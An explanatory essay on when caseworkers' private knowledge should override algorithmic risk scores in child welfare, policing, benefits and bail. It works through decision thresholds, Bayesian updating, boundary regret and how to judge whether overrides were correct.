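# When decision-support models should defer to what caseworkers know and the data do not show

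## What do these tools see, and what can a caseworker know that they cannot?

A decision-support tool is a model or scoring system that informs an official's decision without making it. Public agencies use these tools where officials must decide many cases quickly and a mistake can do serious harm. Most produce a risk score, a number or band that ranks a case by the predicted chance of a stated outcome. "Caseworker" here means any official who reads the score, such as a call screener, social worker, police officer or benefits official.

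In child welfare screening, a screener or a small team decides whether to "screen in" a report of abuse or neglect and send an investigator, or to "screen out" the report and close it. The tool outputs a score for the children concerned. In policing, an officer decides how to protect a victim or what to do with a suspect, and the tool rates the chance of further violence or another offence in bands such as low, medium or high. In benefits administration, an official decides whether to pay, refuse or examine a claim, and the tool outputs a flag or score for the chance that the claim is mistaken or fraudulent.

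Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began scoring calls to its child abuse hotline in August 2016. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county describes the model as the first of its kind in child welfare. Other places followed slowly. A 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union, which *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites, found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare, which does not mean they adopted it. The think tank FREOPP, which favours the tools, lists current users including two counties in Pennsylvania, three in Colorado, Los Angeles County, and Idaho, which runs a statewide model.

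The US federal government wants child welfare agencies to make more use of predictive models. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, an issue brief that the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) published on 5 March 2026, reports that most American agencies still depend on manual forms with preset questions and weights. These are slow to complete and, in ACF's judgement, barely predictive. The brief recommends models that draw on records already in an agency's case management system, for uses from hotline screening to matching children with foster carers. ACF has also offered $6 million in grants for pilots, according to Open Minds' *ACF Offers 10 States $6 Million In Funding To Pilot Predictive Analytics*. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) notes that the Justice Department was reportedly scrutinising Allegheny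 County's tool in 2023, after the Associated Press found possible problems of bias and transparency. The county answered that the tool seemed to have reduced racial disparities, and that staff make the final decisions. The value of staff having the final say depends on what they can add to the tool's prediction.

### Inside one score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a large Colorado county's tool, in which children whose cases came with a score later had fewer hospital admissions for injury. The paper also describes in detail the tool and how the county uses it. A hotline worker writes down what the caller alleges. On the next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers looks up the family's records and hears the full account read aloud. Someone, typically the supervisor, then opens the tool and reads out the score, and the team talks until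 everyone agrees. The teams screen in about 30 percent of reports.

Researchers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, led by Rhema Vaithianathan, built the model from about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child on one report. Its several hundred possible inputs, or features, include demographic facts (but not race, ethnicity or disability), household members' past dealings with child protection, and a limited amount of other social services data. Most of the predictive power comes from those past dealings. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports 461 features in a closely similar model for a Colorado county, including the ages of the child and parents, earlier reports and how they ended, and court involvement.

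The method is logistic regression. Each feature x gets a weight b, and the model turns the weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

The fitting procedure chooses weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible, with a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. This penalty, called LASSO, pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the finished model uses only some of the available features. If one child who later went into foster care and one who did not are picked at random, the model ranks the first higher about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

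The software then sorts the probabilities into twenty bands and shows the band number as a score from 1 to 20. The steps between scores are very uneven. A score of 1 corresponds to a chance of removal below 0.5 percent, a score of 15 to 14 percent and a score of 20 to 48 percent, so reading 15 out of 20 as a 75 percent risk overstates it more than fivefold. If a report names three children with scores of 16, 15 and 17, the screen shows a large 17, with the individual scores to one side and a small chart of removal rates in a corner. Grimon and Mills report that workers knew about the uneven steps, but in meetings the workers seem to have discussed only the score. The tool did not show them why a particular score was high or low.

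The model predicts removal to foster care within two years. Removal is a proxy outcome, a recorded event used in place of the harm people care about. The developers chose it because it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own files. Grimon and Mills found some support for this choice when they checked the scores against hospital records that the developers never had. Children with higher scores went on to suffer more harm. But removal is something an agency does, and abuse that nobody discovers doesn't lead to it. Public descriptions can easily blur this distinction. Allegheny County's page describes its score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. The model the county launched in 2016 predicted two events, placement outside the home and another call to the hotline, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova,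 2020).

The largest gap in the Colorado model is that it doesn't use the caller's current allegation. Two families with the same records get the same score, whether the caller describes a strangled child or an untidy kitchen. Managers trained the teams on cases where the score doesn't match the seriousness of the allegation. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse may get a low score, but state law still requires an investigation. A child with a long history will probably get a high score, though the new allegation may not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

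Workers could look up nearly everything the model uses, so its advantage is that it weighs hundreds of entries the same way every time. That is hard for a team to do in the five to ten minutes it spends on a case in the county Zytek and colleagues observed. The workers' advantage is private information, meaning facts that bear on the outcome and that they have but the model doesn't. Much of what comes up in a discussion is not private information. For example, a screener who wants to go above the score because the family has six earlier reports is counting those reports twice, since the score already reflects them.

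### Four ways for a fact to go missing

Some facts are never recorded. Zytek and colleagues watched screeners work without a model and found that they spent much of their discussion weighing risks against protections, such as whether a trusted adult is active in the child's life or whether a mother has acted to keep an aggressive partner away from her children. Similarly, a benefits file may be missing a payslip, and only the official who rang the claimant knows that the employer has gone out of business. A better database would not supply these facts, because they are known only to a person, and a tool can get them only if it prompts that person to enter them.

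Other facts are in the file, as prose. The Colorado hotline worker types up the allegation, but that text never reaches the state servers that compute the scores. FREOPP notes that many other tools do use details from the person making the report. Still, models often leave out what caseworkers write. Guha (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, examines a risk form from Washington State. Alongside the form, caseworkers write notes that summarise the abuse, discuss the main risk factors and explain their ratings. The ratings become data for models, mostly without the explanations. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms*, reviewed 50 publications on algorithms in American child welfare. More than half focused on predicting the risk of future maltreatment, and the literature as a whole took little account of caseworkers'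 perspectives, including their case notes.

Data can also reach the tool late or contain errors. Colorado copies each day's reports to the state system overnight, starting at about five in the afternoon and taking 12 to 14 hours, so a team may discuss an evening call before the tool can score it. Late calls and emergencies together left about nine percent of calls without a score. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues report, database queries for a time after the launch returned zeros for some inputs whose true values were not zero. In a field that counts past events, a false zero looks the same as a record with no past events. Most of the scores on screen were still correct or close to it, but a screener could notice a badly wrong one only by comparing it with the family's records or with what the caller was saying.

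Finally, a record that was accurate when it was entered can go out of date. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that adults' roles shift as a case develops, so the person listed as the perpetrator at the first scoring may not be the one listed later. One set of Colorado meeting notes mentions parents who had separated three weeks before and children now staying with their father, which changes the household and perhaps who is a danger to whom. The model can also be out of date. The Colorado weights came from reports made between 2010 and 2014, and the teams in the trial used them from late 2020 to early 2022. If the county's practice on removals changed in between, an experienced supervisor would know about a change that the weights did not reflect.

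### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a fact that should override a formula. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book on whether clinicians or statistical rules predict behaviour better, he imagined a formula that gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. We then learn that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the formula. Broken legs are too rare to have appeared in the data used to build it, but everybody understands that someone who has just broken a leg is unlikely to go out.

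The example is persuasive largely because the fact is certain, the formula has no input for it, and its effect on the outcome is large and obvious. The case of the Colorado child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse comes close to meeting these conditions. A screener's feeling that a mother sounded evasive on the telephone does not, although it may still be useful.

Meehl cautioned against overriding formulas freely. His book took up an objection from another psychologist, Gordon Allport, who denied that a delinquent has an 80 percent chance of reoffending merely because 80 percent of delinquents from similar homes do. Allport thought that each person was unique, and that someone who knew all the causes of a person's conduct could predict it perfectly. But nobody knows all the causes, and a clinician who treats every patient as unique can find a reason to override the formula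 in every case. In a 1989 paper with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula will find too many exceptions.

Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 cases out of 100, and two of its 20 mistakes involve a broken leg. A caseworker who reverses the formula only in those two cases gets 82 right. A colleague reverses the same two, plus 18 others on hunches that carry no information. The formula had about 15 of those 18 right and three wrong, so the colleague finishes with around 70 right, fewer than the formula alone, despite catching both real exceptions.

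### Why caseworkers override

An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation or from the action its score implies. In Allegheny, overrides at the top of the scale are easy to identify. If any child on a report had a placement score of 18 or more, the 2016 tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The Colorado tool makes no recommendation, so an outsider who wants to count overrides there must first decide which action a score such as 17 implies.

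Caseworkers may override a tool because they have different information from it, as in the pure case of the broken leg. An override is corrective if the tool was wrong about the case and the override moves the decision towards the right one.

The model and the caseworker may also have different aims. The model predicts how likely removal is, whereas the team has to judge how much good an investigation would do and whether the law permits one. An override can therefore be sound even when the score is accurate. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention other considerations besides foster care risk, such as the agency's resources and any recent investigation of the family, and conclude that a worker can trust a score without following it. In Colorado, 30 percent of the children with the highest score had already been investigated within the previous year. Those children may well have been at high risk,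 but another visit might have achieved little.

Or they may simply be mistaken. American child welfare caseworkers have on average less than two years' experience in the post, Guha notes, and their impressions of a family's risk vary with the race and gender of both worker and family. Courts offer a warning here. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research on pretrial decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. (The opposite mistake, automation bias, consists in accepting the machine's output when one's own evidence should have led elsewhere, and it leaves no override to count.)

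All of these can look identical in an agency's database, each recorded as a high score and a closed report. Later events do not reliably distinguish them either, because agencies see some outcomes only for cases they decided in a certain way. This is known as the selective labels problem.

An override leaves the tool unchanged and relies entirely on the caseworker to notice a problem. With deferral, the model instead hands over the decision, withholds its recommendation, or revises it in light of what the caseworker says. Existing tools do very little of this. Allegheny's tool showed a score only when the records held enough information, which they did for 92.5 percent of reports in the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. This is a crude form of withholding, and it depends on how much data the county holds about a family, regardless of what the screener has just heard on the telephone.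 The Colorado tool has a box for the report's identification number but nowhere to enter what the team knows.

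## When should a caseworker's extra knowledge change the decision?

New information can change what a caseworker believes about a family without changing what the caseworker should do. The decision changes only when the information moves the estimated risk across the threshold above which acting is better than not acting, given the harm each kind of error would do. Whether a fact matters therefore depends on the model's estimate of the risk, the strength of the caseworker's evidence, and the threshold.

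### Setting the threshold

A screener can close a report on a child who later comes to harm, or send an investigator to a family where nothing is wrong. Suppose an agency considers a missed harm four times as bad as a needless investigation. Let the needless investigation cost 1 and the missed harm cost 4, and let p be the probability of harm. Closing the report has an expected cost of 4p, and investigating has an expected cost of 1 − p. Investigating is better when

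4p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/5

so the threshold is 20 percent. In general, the threshold is the cost of acting needlessly divided by the sum of the two costs.

The same calculation also works backwards, from a person's choices to how bad they consider each kind of mistake. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his risk were 20 percent or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Likewise, an agency that knowingly closes reports with a 15 percent risk is treating a missed harm as less than six times as bad as a needless investigation, even if nobody there has put a number on it.

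In benefits work, by contrast, wrongly stopping a family's payments may be worse than paying a mistaken claim. If it is four times as bad, an official should stop payment only when the chance that the claim is mistaken exceeds 80 percent.

Caseworkers do not all apply the same threshold. In *Networked Decisions*, Keddell and Hyslop interviewed child protection social workers at three offices in New Zealand, where similar cases can end in different decisions. They traced the differences to the organisation and its surroundings as well as to the cases. Mansell, an analyst in the country's child protection service, argued in *Stabilisation of the Statutory Child Protection Response* that the agency should decide openly which balance of errors to accept, partly to stop the threshold from shifting. Without such a decision, two caseworkers can agree on all the facts about a family and on the risk,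 but still disagree about what to do.

The calculation assumes that an investigation prevents the harm, that it burdens every family equally, and that the model estimates the probability of that same harm. None of these assumptions holds exactly in Colorado, where the model predicts removal to foster care and many high-scoring children have recently had an investigation.

### Updating the risk

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A risk of 10 percent means one harmful case for every nine harmless ones, or odds of 1 to 9. The rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the new fact turns up in harmful cases than in harmless ones.

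Suppose a caller mentions that a violent former partner has moved back in, and suppose this is three times as common in harmful cases as in others. If the model puts the risk at 10 percent, the new fact raises the odds from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 9, which is a risk of 25 percent. That is above the threshold, so the team should now investigate. If the model puts the risk at 2 percent, the same fact raises the odds from 1 to 49 up to 3 to 49, which is a risk of about 6 percent. That is still below the threshold, so the team should close the report.

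The table adds a reassuring fact of equal strength, one that is three times as common in harmless cases.

| Model's risk | After the alarming fact | After the reassuring fact | Does either change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 1% | No |
| 10% | 25% | 4% | The alarming fact does |
| 30% | 56% | 13% | The reassuring fact does |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | No |

An alarming fact of this strength changes the decision only if the model's risk estimate is between about 8 and 20 percent, and a reassuring one only if the estimate is between 20 and about 43 percent. If the estimate is 2 percent, the team would need a fact about twelve times as common in harmful cases as in other cases. A child's clear account of abuse might be that strong.

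The likelihood ratio has to come from families with the same score. If the score already reflects a fact, such as a family's earlier reports, the ratio among those families may be close to one, even if the fact is three times as common in harmful cases overall. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly distinguishes a source's value on its own from its marginal value, which is what it adds to what the other party already knows.

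### When the fact may be noise

Callers mishear things, exaggerate and sometimes lie, and caseworkers misread people. Suppose that when a caseworker reports the alarming fact, it is genuine with probability g, and otherwise it is noise that has nothing to do with harm. With a model risk of 10 percent, a genuine fact raises the risk to 25 percent and noise leaves it at 10. The caseworker can't tell which it is, so the risk to act on is the average of the two, and investigating pays only if

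25g + 10(1 − g) ≥ 20, which means g ≥ 2/3.

The requirement is so high because acting on noise adds twice as much expected loss as acting on a genuine fact removes. When the fact is genuine, closing the report has an expected loss of 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 and investigating has an expected loss of 0.75, so acting on the fact reduces the loss by 0.25. When the fact is noise, the expected loss is 0.40 for closing and 0.90 for investigating, so acting on it increases the loss by 0.50. A caseworker who is right about such facts 60 percent of the time, which may well feel like good judgement, would do better to ignore them and follow the model.

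The more strongly a fact indicates harm, the less reliable it needs to be. A fact nine times as common in harmful cases as in other cases would raise the risk from 10 to 50 percent, and it would be worth acting on even if it were true only one time in four. Most of what a screener learns by telephone is neither strong nor certain evidence, unlike the broken leg in Meehl's example.

### Boundary regret

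The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a fact before deciding. Suppose the violent former partner has moved back in 30 percent of harmful cases and 10 percent of harmless ones. Among 1,000 reports with a model risk of 10 percent, 100 are harmful and 900 harmless, so he has moved back in 30 harmful and 90 harmless cases. Investigating those 120 families prevents harm equivalent to 120 needless investigations but adds 90 needless investigations. The net gain is 30, or 0.03 per report. Among 1,000 reports at 2 percent, he has moved back in 6 harmful and 98 harmless cases. Investigating them would prevent harm equivalent to 24 needless investigations but add 98. It is better to close these reports even when he has moved back, so asking about him has no value.

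Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, built a measure on this idea. They call it boundary regret: the expected loss from sticking with the action that looked best on the model's estimate alone, after the human's information has come in. Let b be the updated belief, V(b) the expected payoff of the best action under that belief, and r(a, b) the expected payoff, under the same belief, of the action a that the model alone would have recommended. Then

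boundary regret = V(b) − r(a, b).

The caseworker's extra knowledge has zero value whenever the model's action is still the best one, however much that knowledge changes the belief. In the example, its value is 0.25 for a report at 10 percent where the partner has moved back in, and zero for a report where he has not.

Shah and colleagues' main theorem is that the value of consulting the human equals the average boundary regret over everything the human might report. The short proof starts from the fact that the possible updated beliefs must average out to the original belief. Here, 12 percent of reports would raise the belief to 25 percent and the other 88 percent would lower it to about 8 percent, which averages to 10 percent. Always taking the model's action therefore has the same average payoff whether or not anyone consults the human, and the gain comes entirely from cases where the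 answer leads to a different action. In the example, that gain is 12 percent of 0.25, or 0.03, which matches the count above. Shah and colleagues checked the proof by computer, and they describe the identity as a form of a classical result. Their contribution is to use it to judge when human review is worthwhile.

Shah and colleagues then tested how much expertise and decision value differ in practice, using 500 chest X-rays, a standard image classifier and five radiologists. Each radiologist judged whether each of five conditions was present, which gave 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition. The researchers treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth. For each image, they estimated the boundary regret and how much the radiologist's answer improved the classifier's prediction. They did this under three settings for how heavily errors were weighted, keeping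 the images, classifier and radiologists the same.

When the two errors were equally bad, which puts the threshold at one half, the two quantities had an average correlation of +0.48. When a missed disease was five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold was one sixth and the correlation was −0.05. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a missed disease, the threshold was five sixths, the correlation was −0.11, and only seven of the 25 pairings had any boundary regret. In that last setting, Shah and colleagues looked at the tenth of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most. In 97 percent of them the disagreement made no difference to the best action, because the classifier's estimates rarely came near five sixths.

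The result at one sixth is the most relevant to child welfare, where missing a harm is usually the worse error, but it is also the least stable. When Shah and colleagues repeated the test with six versions of the classifier and eight radiologists, the average correlation at one sixth was +0.20, which was weaker than before but still positive. At five sixths, the correlation stayed close to zero. Child welfare agencies also have no standard of truth as convenient as agreement among radiologists.

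The distinction matters most when human attention is scarce. Shah and colleagues compared several methods for choosing which images a radiologist would review when reviews were limited. With equal costs and one case in five reviewed, choosing by expected boundary regret improved the average payoff by 0.164 per case. Choosing the cases closest to the threshold improved it by 0.144. Choosing the cases where the radiologist was expected to add the most to what the classifier captured improved it by 0.092, not much better than the 0.076 from choosing at random. An agency that can't estimate boundary regret could therefore get most of the benefit by sending caseworkers the cases near its threshold.

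All of this depends on correctly judging how bad each kind of error is. When Shah and colleagues ranked cases as if the errors were equally bad, though a miss was really five times as bad, the method chose an entirely different set of cases when the budget covered up to one in five cases. They call the choice between contested objectives a matter of governance. Biased probabilities can also distort the estimates of decision value. In simulations where the model's probabilities were moderately biased, the human's information appeared to have decision value in about half the cases where it had none.

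### When overrides are scarce

When overrides are limited, a fact that takes a case just over the threshold may still not justify using one. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a homelessness caseworker who can override the standard rule a fixed number of times. The rule gives each place to the more vulnerable of two households. The caseworker can see when the other household would benefit more, and must decide whether to use an override now or save it. The best policy is to override only when the gain exceeds the value of having one more override for the remaining cases. With one override and two cases left, that value is the expected gain from using the override on the last case.

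In the child welfare example, acting on a genuine fact today gains 0.25 and the expected gain on the next report is 0.03, so the screener should act now. Waiting becomes more attractive when hundreds of reports are still to come, especially if a few of them would bring very large gains. Pokharel and colleagues also looked at records from St. Louis, where caseworkers shifted their overrides towards whichever type of housing had just had places free up. But the caseworkers also overrode most on Mondays and early in the financial year, so the pattern may reflect staffing and intake schedules as much as careful rationing.

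### When the caseworker has a different threshold

So far the caseworker has weighed the downsides of each action as the agency does. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, considers an agent who weighs them differently. In the model, an agency sees an algorithm's prediction and can act on it or pass the decision to the agent. The agent sees the prediction plus a private signal, but switches from one action to the other at a different level of risk than the agency would. The motivating example is a social worker in Allegheny County who investigates too rarely because investigations are a burden to him.

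Suppose the agency's threshold is 20 percent and this social worker's is 30. When the risk is between the two, the agency wants an investigation and he does not. Xu proves that handing over the decision makes the agency strictly better off only if the social worker's information could move the risk either below both thresholds or above both, depending on what he learns. Information about the violent former partner doesn't meet this condition. It moves his estimate from 10 percent to either 8 or 25 percent, and he closes the report in both cases, so what he knows doesn't change the decision. A fact five times as common in harmful cases as in other cases would raise the risk to about 36 percent, and then he and the agency would both want to investigate.

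Handing the decision to the social worker can also do harm. Suppose a report has a model risk of 40 percent, and both he and the agency would investigate on that score alone. He then learns something reassuring that is half as common in harmful cases as in others, which lowers the risk to 25 percent, and he closes the report. The agency would have investigated, and by its own measure each such closure loses 0.25 on average. If he learns nothing reassuring, he investigates, as the agency would have done without him. His involvement can therefore only make things worse for reports with this score. Xu shows that there is always some risk level where this happens, unless the agency and the social worker have the same threshold for investigating or the social worker's information can settle the matter for certain.

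A better-informed caseworker can therefore make worse decisions. With weaker evidence, the social worker's estimate might have fallen only from 40 to 35 percent, and he would have investigated. With stronger evidence, it might have fallen to 14 percent, and closing the report would have been right. Evidence of moderate strength leads him to the wrong decision because it lowers his estimate below his own threshold for investigating but not below the agency's. His extra knowledge can leave the agency worse off if it must always hand over the decision, but not if it can choose which cases to hand over, because it can then keep the decision in cases like this one.

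A more accurate score can also make decisions worse. Imagine 1,000 reports with an average risk of 15 percent and no score. The violent former partner's return raises the risk to 35 percent, so the social worker investigates every family where he has moved back in. These include 45 harmful and 85 harmless cases, for a net gain of 95. Suppose a tool then correctly sorts the reports into 500 at 10 percent risk and 500 at 20 percent. In the higher group, the social worker still investigates when the partner has returned, for a net gain of 80. In the lower group, the partner's return raises the risk to only 25 percent, so the social worker closes those reports, including 15 in which a child comes to harm. The total net gain falls from 95 to 80, even though the agency has better information.

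Xu applies the argument to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and treats it as a duty always to delegate. This reading is strict, since oversight could also mean auditing a system or having the power to stop it. Xu also assumes that the agency knows the caseworker's threshold and that the caseworker updates by Bayes' rule. The agency's view of the trade-offs is the standard in Xu's model, although a caseworker who disagrees about when to investigate a family may be right. Human review can also fail when everyone agrees on the trade-offs. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations.

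### The case for following the model strictly

If caseworkers overrate their evidence and apply their own thresholds, an agency might do best to forbid overrides altogether. Dawes, Faust and Meehl made the classic case for strict adherence in a 1989 paper and developed it in a later chapter. In 1986 Meehl had counted about 90 studies comparing clinicians with statistical formulas, and barely half a dozen favoured the clinicians even weakly. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl reports a later count of 136 studies, of which no more than 5 percent favoured the clinicians.

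The formulas often won even when the clinicians knew more. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania in which interviewers met prisoners, read their files and rated their prospects. About a quarter of those released failed within a year. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.06 with what happened. A formula based only on the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rule violations reached 0.22. That is a weak prediction, but the interviewers had seen the same background facts and still did worse. (Nobody could observe how the prisoners who were refused parole would have behaved, which leaves room for the interviewers to have been better at choosing whom to refuse. Dawes and colleagues reply that critics have to invent a new excuse of this kind for every study.)

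People can do worse than a formula even when they are shown its answer. In one experiment, participants picked which baseball players had won an award, and they learned that a simple rule was right 70 percent of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups did worse than the rule alone.

Another of their examples deals with special facts about individuals. The psychology department at the University of Oregon planned to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. As a check, Dawes secretly passed on to the admissions committee any applicant below the cut-off who had a particular strength that their grades and scores didn't reflect. The committee didn't rate any of them highly enough to have a chance of admission, because for each one there was an applicant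 above the cut-off with a comparable strength. Similarly, if a team can investigate only 30 of every 100 reports, an alarming fact about a low-scoring family has to be weighed against alarming facts about high-scoring ones.

Clinicians predicted better than formulas in some comparisons, mostly in medicine and mostly when they had information the formula lacked. In one hospital study, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. Dawes and colleagues recommend adding to the formula whatever clinicians believe it is missing, even an overall impression of a person, and then checking whether the addition predicts anything. They do not conclude that doctors should override such systems, and they note that a later version, APACHE-III, did better than doctors' judgement.

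Most of this evidence concerns people weighing many weak clues about hard-to-predict outcomes, where a formula's consistency helps most. Strictly following the model is the sensible default when the caseworker has the same information as the model, or only an impression to add. It is also better when the caseworker's supposed facts are genuine less often than the threshold calculation requires.

The evidence is much weaker against acting on a specific, checkable fact that the model never had. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University who met students whom an algorithm had helped to flag as at risk. They estimate that about two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly well targeted using information outside the algorithm's data, such as money troubles or personal circumstances, though their statistical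 test can only rule expertise out, not prove it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that some judges outperform algorithmic recommendations. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) find that if human and model tend to err in opposite directions, some ways of combining them are guaranteed to improve results on average, even without knowing exactly how good each one's information is.

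Dawes and colleagues advise adding the missing fact to the model, which works for facts that come up often. An agency could give screeners a box to tick when a violent partner has moved back in, and after a few thousand reports it could estimate how much the box should count. That won't work for facts as rare as a broken leg. Even for common facts, until the agency has collected the data, a screener who hears that the partner is back has to decide without the model's help how much that should count.

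## How can anyone tell whether an override was correct?

An agency that lets screeners act on what they hear will want to know how often they are right. The obvious method, counting the overrides that later events seem to support, can overrate poor screeners and underrate good ones.

Suppose a tool flags 100 reports for investigation, and 25 of them would lead to harm if nobody stepped in. A screener overrides the tool on 40 of the 100 and closes them. If she had picked the 40 at random, about 30 would have been harmless, so about 75 percent of her overrides would have been correct. Suppose 32 of her 40 overrides, or 80 percent, are correct. She has then closed 8 harmful reports, compared with about 10 if she had chosen at random. That gain of five percentage points may reflect her knowledge, but it could also be luck, since about one random selection in four would do at least as well.

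Whether 80 percent is good enough depends on how much worse a missed harm is than a needless investigation. If it is four times as bad, her 8 missed harms cancel out the 32 needless investigations she avoided, and she has done no better than if she had always followed the tool. Overrides in the other direction can succeed far less often and still be worthwhile. Say that 50 of 1,000 unflagged reports would lead to harm, and a colleague investigates 40 of the 1,000 and finds 10 harmful cases. He is wrong three times out of four, but picking 40 at random would have found only two on average, and with the same weighting his overrides bring a net gain equal to avoiding 10 needless investigations.

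Doing better than chance is also a weak test of the screener's judgement. The tool could have closed 40 of the flagged reports by itself, starting with the lowest scores. If only 6 of those would have led to harm, the screener's result of 8 is worse than the tool's. A fair test therefore compares her with the tool at the same number of closures.

### Outcomes nobody sees

The example assumes that someone knows which reports would have led to harm. In practice, many outcomes can't be observed because of the decision itself, which is known as the selective labels problem. Bail is the clearest case. If a judge releases a defendant whom the tool would have recommended detaining, later events can prove her wrong, but if she detains one whom it would have recommended releasing, nobody will learn what he would have done if released.

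Assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score undervalues a judge's private information, and the error grows as that information improves. Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants with identical scores would miss court or commit a new offence if released. Using private information, the judge detains 20 people, including 10 of those 20. Among the 80 she releases, 10 offend or miss court, a rate of 12.5 percent. An analyst who applies that rate to the people in jail will conclude that she prevented 2.5 cases of misconduct, when she prevented 10. The same assumption would have given the right answer if she had picked the 20 at random.

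Some researchers estimate how often prisoners would have reoffended by using the rate for released people with the same risk score, though they admit the method has a weakness. *Man and machine* describes one such study, by Stevenson and Doleac, of a sentencing tool in Virginia.

When a child welfare screener closes a report, later abuse may never come to light. If she sends an investigator instead, nobody sees what would have happened without the visit.

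### Outcomes the decision helps to cause

A proxy outcome can make overrides harder to judge, because the decision may influence it directly. Removal to foster care usually follows an investigation, so a screener who overrides a low score and screens the report in makes removal more likely. If the child is then removed, the override will seem correct. Closing a high-scoring report makes removal less likely, and that override will also seem correct if no removal follows. Both effects exaggerate how often overrides are correct.

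A successful investigation has the opposite effect. If the visit prevents the abuse, the file shows a family in which nothing happened, and a correct override looks needless. The two biases may not cancel out, and the agency cannot tell from its own records which is larger.

Arrests are a similarly flawed measure of crime because they depend on what people report and on how many police officers are looking. *Man and machine* treats outcomes such as failure to appear in court as more reliable because they depend much less on police resources.

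### Strictness can look like skill

Researchers must also know what the official was trying to achieve. A sentencing judge may weigh punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending. A study that scores her overrides on reoffending alone will count some deliberate choices as errors. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem.

Even officials with the same aim can have different thresholds. Two judges might rank defendants by risk in the same order, but one releases the safest 70 out of 100 and the other the safest 90. The stricter judge will see less misconduct among the people she releases, but she is no better at predicting it.

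### Comparing judges with the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found a way to deal with these problems for bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023, later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*). Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

Bail suits the purpose because the law gives these judges a narrow aim. They must release most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new offence. They may consider a fact about the defendant only if it is relevant to that risk.

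The city's algorithm adds up points for items such as age at first arrest and earlier convictions. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new offences, which is about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode it in 54 percent of those cases and in 12 percent of the cases where it recommended release.

To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. In symbols, the effect of a judge's discretion is

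Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the same release rate)

where M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. A judge who is merely stricter than the algorithm, but ranks defendants in the same order, gets a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means that her own ranking was worse.

Court records contain M(judge), the misconduct under the judge's decisions, but not M(algorithm), the misconduct there would have been under the algorithm's, because some people whom the algorithm would have released were in jail. Extreme assumptions about the detained defendants don't resolve the comparison. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 98 percent, if none of those defendants would have committed misconduct, to zero, if all of them would have.

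The solution relies on how the court assigns cases. The court runs day and night, and about 60 judges take turns, so people arrested at the same time and place get whichever judge is on shift. Angelova and colleagues checked that judges working comparable shifts received similar defendants. The defendants' underlying risk is therefore about the same for every judge, even though some judges release far more people than others.

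A judge who released every defendant at or below some score would reveal that group's true average risk, since none of their outcomes would be hidden. Where no judge did so, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those released, drew a straight line through the points, and read off its value at a release rate of 100 percent. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8 percent for defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7 percent for all defendants. The researchers repeated this at many scores to estimate the misconduct rate if releases followed the algorithm, across the whole range of the judges' release rates.

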